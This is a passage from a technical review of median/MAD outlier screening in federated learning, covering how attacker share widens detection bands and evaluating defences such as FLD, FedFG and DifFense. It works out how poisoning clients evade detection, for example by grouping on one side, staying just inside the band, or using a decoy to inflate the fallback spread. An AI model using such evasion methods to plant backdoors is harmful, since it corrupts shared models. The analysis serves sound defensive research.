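The first effect can be large in a big model. Diakonikolas and Kane show that attackers with share ε can move each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median by only about ε times the honest SD, but that over d parameters these errors can add up to a distance of order ε√d. In the earlier model with 10,000 independent parameters, if 20% of clients in a very large round are attackers and each submits 1.37 for every parameter, the median of each parameter moves from 0 to 0.32, and the reference point moves by 32.

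Honest updates lie about 100 from the true centre and the attackers' updates lie 137 from it, which is more than 50 SDs beyond the typical honest distance. Both lie about 105 from the shifted median. The attackers' scores are then typical, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided band can catch them at any multiplier. In practice, parameters are not independent and attackers rarely know the honest updates so well. A check for near-identical submissions would also expose this group. Al-Masri leaves coordinated attacks that displace the median to future work.

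Some of FedMAST's features are more vulnerable to extreme updates because they measure distance or angle from the round's *mean*, which a single update can shift by any amount. An update large enough to shift the mean far should at least stand out in the features that measure size.

A reference that does not depend on the round's submissions avoids the first contamination. AlignIns uses the current global model, Shrestha and Joshi's accuracy score uses held-out images, and Nakamura's similarity score uses a simulated fake. Each has its own weakness. For example, earlier rounds may already have damaged the global model, and the held-out images may not represent every client's data. All three are still subject to the second contamination, because the server computes the centre and spread from all the scores, including the attackers'.

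## How the threshold moves as attackers become a larger share

As attackers become a larger share of the clients in a round, the median moves towards their scores and the MAD grows. Both changes raise the upper limit of the band, slowly at first and then very quickly as the share approaches one half.

### The band with a group of attackers on one side

Take a very large round in which honest scores are normal with mean 0 and SD 1, and in which the attackers, with share ε, all score far above them. The band then follows in four steps:

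1. Half of all scores lie below the median, m, and all of those are honest. So (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½, which gives m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).
2. Half of all scores lie within one raw MAD, s, of the median, and those are honest too. So (1 − ε)(Φ(m + s) − Φ(m − s)) = ½.
3. Dividing by 1 − ε gives Φ(m + s) − Φ(m − s) = 1/(2(1 − ε)). There is no simple formula for s, but a computer can solve the equation numerically.
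4. With a multiplier of two scaled MADs, the upper limit is m + 2 × 1.4826 × s.

At an attacker share of 20%, 1/(2 × 0.8) is 0.625, so m is 0.32. An s of 0.93 satisfies the third step, because Φ(1.25) − Φ(−0.61) is about 0.625. The upper limit is 0.32 + 2.97 × 0.93, or about 3.1. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. Its last column is for cases where half the attackers score far above the honest models and half score far below. All values are in standard deviations of the honest scores.

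| Attacker share | Median | Raw MAD | Upper limit, attackers on one side | Upper limit, attackers split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.77 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.93 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.24 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.94 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 2.67 | 9.3 | 5.0 |

With a multiplier of two scaled MADs, the cutoff rises from 2 SDs when there are no attackers to 3.1 when 20% of the models are malicious and 6.7 when 40% are. With a multiplier of three, it rises from 3.0 SDs to 4.5 and 9.6. The rule still catches any minority that is far enough out, whereas a cutoff of two SDs from the mean misses a tight group that makes up 20% or more of the models, however far out it is.

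The calculation only requires each attacker to score above m + s, and the attackers' scores don't need to be similar. Scoring further above that point doesn't widen the band any more. At a share of 40%, the limit is 6.7 whether the attackers score 6 or 7, so only the group at 7 is flagged.

Attackers are easier to catch when they split into groups on opposite sides of the honest models, because the median then stays at 0. The MAD has the same breakdown point either way, but below that point, attackers who gather on one side get a wider band of values that the rule doesn't flag.

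The wider band also lets more honest models through. As the attackers' share rises from zero to 20%, the lower limit falls from −2.0 to −2.4, and the fraction of honest models outside the band drops from 4.6% to 0.8%. A low false-flag rate during an attack can therefore mean that the attack has widened the band.

The server cannot fix this by lowering the multiplier unless it knows the attackers' share. To keep the upper limit at two standard deviations above the honest models' mean, it would need a multiplier of 1.2 scaled MADs when attackers make up 20% of the models, and 0.36 when they make up 40%. In a round with no attackers, those multipliers would flag 22% and 72% of honest models.

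### Why this is the worst case

No arrangement of the attackers' scores produces a higher limit than grouping them far to one side. Attackers can't push the median above m, because the honest scores below m already make up half the round. For a given median, the MAD is largest when all attackers are more than one MAD away. The MAD also grows as the median moves away from the honest centre, because a window around the median then contains fewer honest scores and must be wider to cover half the round. Grouping the attackers far to one side moves the median to m and keeps every attacker more than one MAD from it.

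An estimate's maximum bias is the largest error that a given share of bad values can cause in it. Rousseeuw presents it as the link between the influence function, which describes the effect of a single outlier, and the breakdown point, which describes total failure. His course compares a single outlier to a small weight, whose effect is proportional to the load, and total failure to the effect of a large weight, which is not proportional.

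The band follows the same pattern. Based on the influence functions of the median and the scaled MAD, its upper limit should rise by about 0.036 honest SDs for each percentage point of attackers. This estimate is fairly close at a 10% share, giving 2.36 when the true limit is 2.43. At 40% it gives 3.4, about half the true limit. Results for a few stray outliers are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a large coordinated group.

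The one-sided group is also a standard case in the literature. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* finds the maximum bias of a broad class of estimates of the centre by placing all the bad values at one point and moving that point ever further out. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Bias Robust Estimation of Scale*, derived the maximum bias of a similar class of measures of spread as a function of the contaminated fraction. The position of the bad values also matters. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) tested a version of the MAD for angles with 5%, 10% and 20% contamination. The error grew with the share of bad values, but it was negative when they lay near the centre of the data, meaning that the estimated spread was too small.

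Adding clients to the round reduces the random error in the median and MAD, but not the error that a fixed share of attackers causes, so it does not lower the limits in the table. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) explains that the maximum bias governs an estimator's behaviour once the sample is large enough.

Rules with the same 50% breakdown point can also set different limits when attackers hold a smaller share. In *The identification of multiple outliers*, Davies and Gather likewise found that methods with equally high breakdown points differed in their worst-case behaviour. The shorth, an alternative to the MAD, measures spread by the shortest interval that contains half the scores. *Bias Comparisons of Robust Estimators of Scale Parameter* found that its bias curve lies below the MAD's everywhere for a family of symmetric, single-peaked distributions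 that includes the normal. The shorth does better because its interval can stay centred on the honest scores when the median moves. If the server keeps the median as its centre but replaces the MAD with the shorth, rescaled to estimate the SD, the upper limit falls from 6.7 to 5.1 when attackers make up 40% of the models, but only from 3.1 to 2.9 when they make up 20%.

Changing the measure of spread to suit skewed scores can let attackers move the threshold further. A server might compute the MAD only from scores above the median, to reduce false flags from a long upper tail. But attackers with a quarter of all scores then supply half the scores in that calculation. The threshold's upper limit is 3.9 when attackers' share is 20%, and there is no limit at 25%. *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness with Applications to Image Data and Video* (2016), which also treats the two sides separately,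 gives its formula for the worst upward error only for shares below 25%.

### Four, five and six attackers among ten clients

In the running example, suppose the clients with the highest honest scores become attackers one by one. The attackers score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and so on, and the server flags any score more than two scaled MADs from the median.

| Attackers | Median | Raw MAD | Band | Models the server flags |
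|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 to 1.74 | Both attackers |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.56 to 1.74 | All three attackers |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 2.04 | All four attackers |
| 5 | 3.05 | 2.10 | −3.18 to 9.28 | None |
| 6 | 5.05 | 0.40 | 3.86 to 6.24 | All four honest clients |

With four attackers, the upper limit of 2.04 is 7.2 SDs above the mean of the six honest scores, close to the 6.7 that the large-sample formula gives. The attackers' scores are extreme enough to fall outside even this wider band.

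With a fifth attacker, the middle two scores are now 1.1 and 5.0, one from each group, so the median is 3.05. Every client is about two units from the median, and the MAD is also about two units, so even the most extreme score is only 0.75 scaled MADs away.

The same thing happens with any two tight groups of equal size. Each model is about one raw MAD from the midpoint, or 0.67 scaled MADs, so no commonly used multiplier flags any of them. *FedNIA* (2025) therefore assumes fewer attackers than honest clients, and treats an exact tie as a violation of that assumption.

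With six attackers, the honest clients are the 40% minority, and the server flags them if they lie more than about 6.7 of the attackers' SDs from the attackers' centre. Attackers who coordinate may well have more similar scores than honest clients. If their SD is half as large, the server flags honest models that are only 3.4 honest SDs away. With six honest clients and four attackers, the attackers would have to be twice as far away to be flagged.

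Whether the server rejects the honest models depends on what the score measures. A rule that flags only high scores would accept all ten clients in the last row, because the honest scores are low. If the score is a distance from the centre of the submitted models, a majority of attackers also moves that centre, so the honest models have the large distances and the same rule removes them. The server would then average only malicious updates, which is worse than not screening.

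### How much harm accepted attackers can do

In the simplest case, the scored quantity is also the one that the server averages, as it would be for a model with a single parameter. Attackers do the most damage if they all score just below the upper limit. The average then moves by the attacker share times that limit, which is 0.2 × 3.1 or about 0.6 honest SDs at a share of 20%. (The server also discards a few honest models, which adds about 0.02.)

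The table compares this with a server that takes the median of the submitted values without screening them. Attackers can move a plain average by any amount, however small their share.

| Attacker share | Median alone | Screen at 2 scaled MADs, then average | Screen at 3 scaled MADs, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 1.27 | 1.82 |
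| 40% | 0.97 | 2.69 | 3.84 |
| 45% | 1.34 | 4.16 | 5.95 |

Screening followed by averaging cannot have a smaller maximum bias than the median. The median has the smallest maximum bias of any estimate that shifts with the data, and a screened average is one of these estimates. When attackers make up 20% of the total, the maximum bias of the screened average is about twice that of the median, and at 40% it is almost three times as large.

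If the attackers are instead beyond the limit, the server removes them all and the average is unaffected, while the median still moves by 0.32 at a 20% share, wherever they are. Screening therefore works better against crude attacks, whereas the median works better against attackers who score just inside the band. With no attackers, the screened average is also more precise than the median because it uses nearly all the honest values.

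These bounds apply only loosely to whole models. A score combines thousands of parameters into one number, so limiting the score does not limit which parameters an attacker can change. In the earlier model with 10,000 independent parameters, honest updates lie about 100 from the centre, and their distances have an SD of 0.7. When attackers make up 20% of the models, the upper limit on distance is about 102, even if the centre does not move. Accepted attackers could then move the average by up to 0.2 × 102, or about 20. If all of that movement were in one direction, it would equal 20 honest SDs in that direction, compared with 0.6 in the single-parameter case.

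The coordinate-wise median can itself move by 32 in that model, with each parameter shifting by 0.32. Whether the median is the safer choice for a whole model therefore depends on whether one large change or many small ones would do more harm.

Harm is also not proportional to distance from the median. A small change in the right parameters can plant a backdoor, while a much larger change elsewhere may have no visible effect. The bound also covers only one round, and attackers who stay inside the band can push the model in the same direction again in the next. Training by honest clients tends to correct a loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it does little directly to remove a backdoor because their data contains no examples with the trigger.

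### The share in one round

The share in the current round sets the band, and with random selection it can be far above the share in the whole population.

If ten clients are drawn at random from a very large population in which 30% are attackers, the number of attackers in the round follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly five is 10.3%, of six 3.7%, of seven 0.9% and of eight or more 0.2%. In about 15% of rounds, then, at least half the clients are attackers. The table gives the probability of an attacker share of at least half for other cases.

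| Clients in the round | 20% attackers overall | 30% attackers overall | 40% attackers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 15.0% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 4.8% | 24.5% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 0.24% | 9.8% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 0.002% | 2.7% |

Training takes many rounds, so even a small risk in each round adds up. With ten clients per round and attackers making up 20% of all clients, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 100 rounds lacks an honest majority. With 10% attackers, the chance is still 15%. Drawing 50 clients per round instead of ten nearly eliminates this risk when 20% of all clients are attackers, but helps much less at 40%.

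The band also varies in rounds where honest clients keep their majority. When 20% of all clients are attackers, 32% of ten-client rounds contain three or more attackers, and 9% contain exactly four. In rounds with four, the upper limit is roughly 6.7 honest SDs, compared with 3.1 in an average round. An attacker who submits the same kind of model every time might therefore fail in most rounds and succeed in a few.

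Experiments often remove the risk of a round drawing an unusually large share of attackers by fixing the number in each round. *FedNIA*, for example, assumes for simplicity that every client takes part in every round, so the share of attackers in each round equals the share overall. Defending against exactly three attackers among ten clients is easier than defending when each round samples its clients from a large population that is 30% malicious.

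### FLD and the distance its attackers needed

An early test of the MAD rule at different shares came from Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD*. Their system scores each layer of a model separately, because changes in one layer can disappear in a total over the whole model:

1. For each layer, the server computes a connectivity-based outlier factor, which compares a model's distance from its neighbours with the neighbours' distances from theirs.
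2. It takes the median and raw MAD of these factors across the clients, and marks the layer as anomalous if its factor is at least three raw MADs from the median in either direction.
3. It excludes a model if at least half of its layers are anomalous, and averages the rest.

Lin and colleagues selected ten clients for each round and made zero to four of them malicious. Without a defence, ten rounds of attack on a CIFAR-10 model raised the backdoor's success rate to 69% with one attacker and 86% with four. They report that FLD identified the malicious clients at every share from 10% to 40%, and that it barely affected accuracy when there were no attackers.

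The FLD paper does not report how far apart the scores were, but the formula for the band gives an estimate. If honest scores are normal and all attackers score above them, the upper limit (the median plus three raw MADs) is 2.5 honest standard deviations above the honest mean when attackers make up 10% of clients, 3.1 at 20%, 4.3 at 30% and 6.8 at 40%. So if FLD really caught all four attackers in a round of ten, each must have scored at least about seven honest standard deviations above the honest mean in at least half its layers.

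That is a large distance for attackers who built up the backdoor over several rounds, instead of scaling up their updates, to avoid detection. The estimate is rough, because a round of ten gives a noisy MAD and outlier factors probably have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. A model's outlier factor also depends on its neighbours. Four very similar malicious models could be one another's nearest neighbours, and each might then look ordinary.

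The evidence for detection is also partly indirect, because Lin and colleagues plotted the backdoor's success rate. A low rate doesn't prove that the server caught every attacker. SURA's tests, for example, suppressed backdoors while accepting some malicious updates. A model that is unusual in fewer than half its layers passes the vote, however extreme those layers are. Another attack in the study, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, still succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 76% without a defence.

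### Newer tests at higher shares

In *FedFG*, Wang, Pan and Yao (2026) tested a one-sided cutoff of three scaled MADs with ten clients, all participating in every round. Each client keeps the first part of its network private and submits the second part, which turns internal features into predictions. It also submits a generator that imitates the private part's output. The server combines the generators to produce artificial features, then runs every client's second part on them. A client's score is the average distance between its predicted probabilities and those of each of the other clients.

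This score becomes less informative as the number of attackers rises, even before the band widens. Suppose a of n clients are attackers, the models within each group make nearly the same predictions, and the distance between an honest and a malicious model is D. An honest client differs from a of the other n − 1 clients, so it scores aD/(n − 1). An attacker differs from n − a of them and scores (n − a)D/(n − 1). The gap between the two groups is

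(n − 2a)D / (n − 1)

With ten clients, the gap shrinks from 0.89D with one attacker to 0.22D with four and zero with five. The next table combines this shrinking gap with the rising limit for a multiplier of three. Its last column shows the smallest D at which the server flags the attackers, in SDs of the honest clients' scores.

| Attackers among ten | Upper limit, in honest SDs | Gap between the groups | Smallest D |
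|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.89D | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.67D | 6.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.44D | 14 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 0.22D | 43 |
| 5 | no limit | 0 | never |

Going from one attacker to four raises the required difference more than tenfold. With six, the formula gives a negative difference, so honest clients have the higher scores and the one-sided rule is more likely to flag them than the attackers.

Wang and colleagues report that, with three attackers, the cutoff stayed above every honest score and below every malicious one for all 100 rounds. This held on handwritten digits for two attacks, one that reversed the attackers' updates and one that manipulated the direction of the combined update, though the margin was narrower for the second. Both attacks must have changed the models' predictions by much more than honest clients ordinarily differ from one another.

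Wang and colleagues also raised the attackers' share to 50% on clothing images, and found little or no loss of accuracy. The MAD rule is unlikely to explain this result, because at 50% attackers and honest clients get the same score if each group is tightly clustered. FedFG has a second filter, which measures how often each client's model predicts the intended labels of the artificial features, and drops clients that score less than half the average. A reversed update ruins a model's predictions, so this filter may have caught attackers that the MAD rule could not.

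A comparison of FedFG with the coordinate-wise median fits the earlier point about crude attacks. On evenly distributed clothing images with reversed updates, the median's accuracy was 81% with one attacker among ten clients, 74% with two and 31% with three, while FedFG stayed at 84% throughout. Attackers this far from the other clients have no influence once the server removes them, but they shift the median in every round. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the MAD rule, because FedFG also gives more weight to clients with more accurate predictions.

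Attacks usually began at round 20, after a period of honest training. When they began at the start, FedFG failed in one case, where 30% of clients were attackers who reversed their updates and the digits were unevenly distributed. With the ordinary digits and the same share and type of attackers, the cutoff had separated attackers and honest clients from the first round. The uneven data probably widened the spread of honest clients' scores, so the cutoff needed a larger difference between the two groups to separate them at the same share of attackers.

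The paper's proof that training converges does not establish what share of attackers is safe. It assumes that the server identifies the honest clients exactly in all but a small fraction δ of rounds, and the attacker share does not appear in the result. With the paper's recommended step size, the error term for failed rounds is proportional to δ√R, where R is the number of rounds, so for any fixed δ above zero the guarantee weakens as training goes on. If a server applied the outlier test to ten clients from a large population with 30% attackers, honest clients would lack a majority in 15% of rounds, so δ could hardly be small unless the second filter worked without the first.

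*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* also tests attacker shares of up to one half, with one to five attackers among ten clients per round and cutoffs of three scaled MADs. The attack was LGA, which aligns malicious updates with honest ones.

| Attackers among ten | Average backdoor success | Success in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27% | 0.71% |
| 2 | 1.17% | 1.13% |
| 3 | 3.14% | – |
| 5 | 8.15% | 14.32% |

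Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 96% throughout. With five attackers, the backdoor was still becoming more effective, since its success in the final round was well above the average.

In the paper's main test of LGA, the MAD-based measures caught almost no malicious updates, and the spectral score made nearly all the detections. These figures therefore don't show that a MAD rule can cope with a round that is half malicious. The spectral score's cutoff is the 85th percentile across every client that has taken part at least five times, so it does not depend on an honest majority in the round. However, no more than 15% of those clients can exceed the cutoff, so the spectral score must miss some attackers if they make up a larger share.

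## Honest models flagged by mistake, and a deviation that falls to zero

Honest models can fall outside the band because their clients have unusual data or because honest scores have a long tail. The MAD can also be far too small when scores tie or few clients take part.

### Honest clients with rare data

Suppose the two highest scorers in the running example are honest hospitals with older scanners, and both score 2.0. The upper limit is 1.74, so the server flags both. The ten scores would be the same if two attackers had scored 2.0.

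The rule excludes honest clients most readily when few others have similar data. A large group of honest clients on one side of the median widens the band of accepted models, just as a large group of attackers does. A smaller group widens it less, so the server excludes its clients for smaller differences.

Excluding honest clients can also make them look more anomalous in later rounds. Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value is 0 for 80% of clients and 1 for the rest, and each client's update is proportional to the distance between the current value and its own best value. If the server averages all the updates, the parameter settles at 0.2, and the minority's updates are four times as large as the majority's. If the server excludes the minority, the parameter settles at 0, so the majority's updates shrink to almost nothing while the minority's grow. A score based on update size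 then separates the two groups more clearly than before.

*FLARE* (2025) makes the same criticism of robust averaging methods, which can penalize honest clients who hold unique or rare data. Two 2026 studies already described provide the best measurements of this problem. Very uneven data more than doubled the false-flag rate in Shrestha and Joshi's tests. In the FedMAST experiments, the five clients with the most rejections contributed to the model only about 36% as often as a typical honest client.

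Other recent studies report accuracy instead of false flags. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested a defence called FedLAW on CIFAR-100 with attackers who trained on wrong labels. Making the clients' data much more uneven reduced accuracy from 42.3% to 32.1% with 10% attackers, and from 37.5% to 21.5% with 40% attackers. Uneven data is harder to learn from even without attackers, but the larger loss with more attackers (16 points, up from 10) suggests that the two problems make each other worse. *FedIDM* (2026) also found that its defence lost accuracy as the data became more uneven.

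One possible remedy is to make honest updates more alike. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested two ways of doing this with ten clients, three of them malicious. Clients either trained for several steps before each submission or used momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. Both techniques seemed to make the defences more robust when all clients had similar data. When the clients' data differed, neither helped consistently, because the honest updates still pointed in very different directions.

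A server that knows which hospitals use which scanner could instead compute a separate band for each group. That protects honest minorities, but it also lets fewer attackers form a majority, such as two in a group of three clients.

The choice of score probably matters more than either remedy, since SURA flagged few honest models even on very uneven data.

### Scores with a long upper tail

Even when all clients draw their data from the same source, many scores, such as distances, are skewed. A common model for such scores is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is normal. Suppose the logarithms of the honest scores have a mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5, which is moderate skew. The false-flag rate for a very large round with no attackers follows in four steps:

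1. The median score is e⁰ = 1.
2. The raw MAD, s, satisfies Φ(2 ln(1 + s)) − Φ(2 ln(1 − s)) = ½, which gives s ≈ 0.327.
3. With a multiplier of two scaled MADs, the band runs from 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 to 1 + 0.97 = 1.97.
4. The fraction of scores above 1.97 is 1 − Φ(2 ln 1.97), or about 8.8%. Practically none lie below 0.03.

If the scores had been normally distributed, 2.3% of them would have fallen above the upper limit. If the server takes logarithms first, the scores become normal and the rate returns to 2.3% on each side. The table shows the fraction flagged above the upper limit.

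| k (scaled MADs) | Original scores | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.13% |
| 3.5 | 2.4% | 0.02% |

The mismatch grows in relative terms as the multiplier rises, with the skew multiplying false flags by about four at k = 2 and by about a hundred at k = 3.5. Even at the cautious setting of k = 3.5, the server would flag more than 2% of honest models.

Taking logarithms also lets attackers' models have higher scores without being flagged, because it raises the upper limit from 1.97 to 2.72 in the original units. If 20% of the models come from attackers with very high scores, the limit is about 2.6 without logarithms and 4.7 with them. Logarithms require positive scores, so they can't be used on cosines or changes in accuracy, which can be negative.

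Another approach is the double MAD, which uses one MAD for scores below the median and another for scores above it. Real Statistics' *Double MAD* recommends it for skewed data. In the log-normal example, the upper MAD is 0.40 and the limit is 2.19, so the server still flags 5.9% of honest models. This removes less than half of the excess false flags. Attackers who make up a quarter of the round can also push the upper limit as high as they like.

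### When most scores are the same

If more than half the scores are equal, the median is that shared value. More than half the distances from the median are then zero, so the MAD is also zero. This can easily happen when the score is a count.

Suppose a server counts each model's mistakes on 20 test images. Six honest clients' models make 2 mistakes each, two make 3 and one makes 1, while an attacker's model makes 15. The median is 2 and the MAD is 0, so a cutoff set at any multiple of the MAD is also 0, and every model that differs from the median exceeds it. The server flags the attacker, but also three honest clients whose models differ from the median by one mistake.

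The problem gets much worse if the server flags every model whose distance is *at least* k MADs. The six tied models then meet the condition too, because 0 ≥ k × 0, and the server flags all ten. Lin and colleagues' FLD also uses an inclusive inequality, though its outlier factors are unlikely to tie. If the program instead divides each distance by the MAD, the tied models give 0/0. Most software treats this as "not a number", which makes the comparison with k false, so the tied models pass.

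Oracle's *Median and Median Absolute Deviation Method (MAD)*, the documentation for a forecasting product, warns that the method can be too aggressive with values that are not very different. When the MAD is zero, programmers usually substitute another measure of spread. The table applies four substitutes to the example with a multiplier of 3. Every attacker makes 15 mistakes, and the second and third attackers replace the two honest clients who made 3.

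| Used in place of the zero MAD | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny constant, such as 0.000001 | Flags the attacker and 3 honest clients | Flags both and 2 honest clients | Flags all three and 1 honest client |
| A minimum spread of one mistake | Flags the attacker | Flags both | Flags all three |
| The standard deviation | Flags the attacker | Flags nobody | Flags nobody |
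| The scaled mean absolute deviation | Flags the attacker | Flags both | Flags nobody |

The tiny constant prevents division by zero but not the false flags, because a difference of one mistake is still a million times the constant.

The minimum spread gives the best results here because one mistake is a sensible unit. It sets a fixed tolerance of three mistakes, and an attacker who stays within it passes. The server also has to choose the minimum in the units of the score, so the rule loses one advantage of the MAD, which is that it adapts to any scale. The right minimum is hard to determine when the score is a distance between models with millions of parameters, and it may change as training converges. Al-Masri's FedTether uses a minimum spread like this.

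Falling back on the standard deviation, as SURA does, allows masking again. Two attackers raise it to 5.5 mistakes, which puts each only 2.4 SDs from the median. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the median, scaled in the table by 1.2533 to match the SD of normal data. It resists masking slightly better, but a single extreme score can still make it arbitrarily large.

Attackers can sometimes trigger the fallback themselves. Suppose four of six honest clients score exactly 1.0 and the other two score 0.9 and 1.1. Two of the four attackers also score 1.0, so six of the ten scores tie and the MAD is zero. The other two attackers submit a harmful model that scores 5.0 and a decoy that scores 52, which raises the SD to 16. The server flags the decoy but accepts the harmful model and the two attackers' models that scored 1.0.

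*Quantile absolute deviation* (Akinshin, 2022) generalizes the MAD by replacing the median of the distances with another quantile, for data on which the MAD behaves badly, including data with many equal values. A higher quantile tolerates more ties but fewer attackers. If the server uses the 70th percentile, the spread stays above zero until about 70% of the scores tie, but attackers need only about 30% of the round to inflate it without limit.

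### DifFense and its two-step MAD

The clearest test of these variants on a federated task comes from Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*. Their system, DifFense, doesn't need to read the models' parameters. The server only feeds images to each model and looks at the predictions:

1. It starts with a few labelled images, 20 by default, and handles each class of image separately.
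2. It averages each model's predictions over the images of a class, reduces the averages to two dimensions, and sorts the models into two clusters.
3. It alters the images slightly to push the centres of the two clusters further apart, then repeats the clustering. It does this 20 times, which exaggerates any difference in how the models behave.
4. Every model in the larger cluster gets the same score, twice that cluster's spread. Every model in the smaller cluster gets the distance between the two centres.
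5. It averages each model's scores over the classes and looks for outliers.

Step 4 produces ties by design. If the same models form the larger cluster for every class, more than half the scores are equal and the MAD is zero. Kim and colleagues therefore created the two-step MAD. Let qᵢ be a model's distance from the median score and MAD₁ the ordinary raw MAD. The second MAD is a weighted average:

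MAD₂ = (share of models with qᵢ ≤ MAD₁) × MAD₁ + (share with qᵢ > MAD₁) × (median of the qᵢ above MAD₁)

The server accepts every model within MAD₁ of the median. It divides each remaining model's distance from the median by MAD₂ and flags the model if the result is above 3.

Kim and colleagues compared the three kinds of MAD on CIFAR-10. Training ran for 300 rounds, with ten of the 50 clients chosen at random in each round. One client was an attacker who trained the model to label certain cars, such as green ones, as airplanes, and multiplied its update by ten.

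| | Ordinary MAD | Double MAD | Two-step MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate | 23.17% | 1.17% | 6.7% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average backdoor success | 6.09% | 14.34% | 0.41% |
| Final accuracy | 88.31% | 89.21% | 89.41% |

The ordinary MAD's false flags probably come from the clustering. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even when all ten models are honest, and when the MAD is zero the server flags every model in the smaller cluster. The attacker took part in only about a fifth of the rounds, so most of the false flags must have come from rounds with no attack.

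The double MAD probably failed because the attacker's own score determined the threshold it was tested against. If the attacker is the only client above the median, the upper MAD, which is the median distance on that side, equals the attacker's own distance. The attacker is then exactly one upper MAD from the median, however extreme its score, and passes at a cutoff of 3. The backdoor succeeded about as often as under plain averaging, where its success rate was 14.85%.

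The difference in backdoor success between the ordinary and two-step MADs means little, since both excluded the attacker. Even a clean model sometimes mistakes a car for an airplane, and the test used variations of only 15 images. In another experiment with 20 images from ten classes, the two-step MAD again missed no attackers, but backdoor success averaged 5.34%.

Final accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm from false flags. With the ordinary MAD, the server discarded almost a quarter of honest updates, yet accuracy was less than one percentage point below the 89.06% of plain averaging. When many clients have similar data, the remaining updates can make up for the discarded ones. Other clients can't make up for the loss of a client with rare data, but losing its updates would barely change the average accuracy over all test images.

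### The limit hidden in the two-step MAD

Kim and colleagues conclude that DifFense detects "any number of adversaries". But the formula for MAD₂ implies a limit. Suppose the honest models' scores all tie and the attackers, with share ε, all score a distance D higher:

1. The median is the honest score, so MAD₁ = 0.
2. A fraction 1 − ε of the distances are zero, and the median of the rest is D.
3. Therefore MAD₂ = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D = εD.
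4. Each attacker's result is D / (εD) = 1/ε.

A cutoff of 3 therefore stops working once attackers make up a third of the clients in a round. With ten clients, three attackers score 3.33 each and the server flags them, but four score 2.5 each and pass, however extreme their models are. A cutoff of 2 would catch any minority in this case.

Kim and colleagues partly intended the dependence on group size. They reasoned that models in the smaller cluster are more likely to be malicious if they make up 10% of the round than if they make up 40%. But when the majority ties, D cancels, so the distance between the clusters has no effect. An honest group of one, two or three clients among ten exceeds the cutoff even if it differs only slightly from the rest, so clients with rare data are again the most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

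When the honest scores do not tie, the limit is lower, and the two-step MAD fails once attackers make up more than about a quarter of the round. With three attackers in the running example, at 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the ordinary raw MAD is 0.20 and the server flags all three. With the two-step MAD, five distances exceed 0.20, and three of them belong to attackers, so the median of the five is 3.85. MAD₂ is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 3.85, or about 2.03. The attackers' results lie between 1.9 and 2.0, so all three pass at a cutoff of 3.

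The experiments did not reach the tied limit because they included at most three attackers among the 50 clients, so a round of ten clients could never contain four attackers. All three would appear together in only 0.6% of rounds, or about twice in 300. The miss rate stayed at zero in these experiments.

### The MAD of ten scores

The scaled MAD is also too small on average in a round of ten clients, so a server should replace 1.4826 with a larger factor. In *Finite-sample bias-correction factors for the median absolute deviation*, Akinshin (2022) traces a series of such corrections back to Croux and Rousseeuw in 1992 and recalculates the factors using up to a billion simulated samples of each size.

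| Clients | Factor for the raw MAD |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.804 |
| 10 | 1.625 |
| 20 | 1.546 |
| 50 | 1.507 |
| 100 | 1.494 |

These factors differ from those of Park and colleagues by less than 0.001. For ten or more clients, Croux and Rousseeuw's original formula, which multiplies the scaled MAD by n/(n − 0.8), is accurate enough for screening. At ten clients, this is the same as multiplying the unscaled MAD by 1.612.

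Correcting the bias solves only a small part of the problem. For a 5% chance of flagging any of ten honest clients, the textbook multiplier is 2.80. The correction raises it to 3.07, about a fifth of the way to the 4.19 in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulation. Most of the remaining gap comes from random variation in the MAD.

Averaging the MADs from several rounds, much as Park and colleagues averaged MADs from several small groups, would reduce that variation. Over ten independent rounds of ten clients each, the standard error would fall from 34% of the true SD to about 11%. The bias would remain, so correcting it matters more when the server averages rounds. Averaging also assumes that the spread of honest scores stays the same from round to round. An attack in one round would also affect the band in later rounds.

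Another option is to estimate the median more precisely with the Harrell–Davis estimator, which uses a weighted average of all the sorted values instead of only the middle one or two. In Akinshin's simulations with ten values, it made the MAD 34% more efficient. But it gives every value some weight, so its breakdown point is zero and one sufficiently extreme score can ruin the estimate. A trimmed version, which uses only values near the middle, makes the MAD 13% more efficient. With ten clients it uses the middle four values, so it can withstand three extreme scores, whereas the ordinary MAD can withstand four.

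### Sₙ and Qₙ as replacements

Rousseeuw and Croux's alternatives to the MAD, Sₙ and Qₙ, both use the distances between pairs of scores instead of distances from a centre. NIST's *SN SCALE* defines Sₙ as

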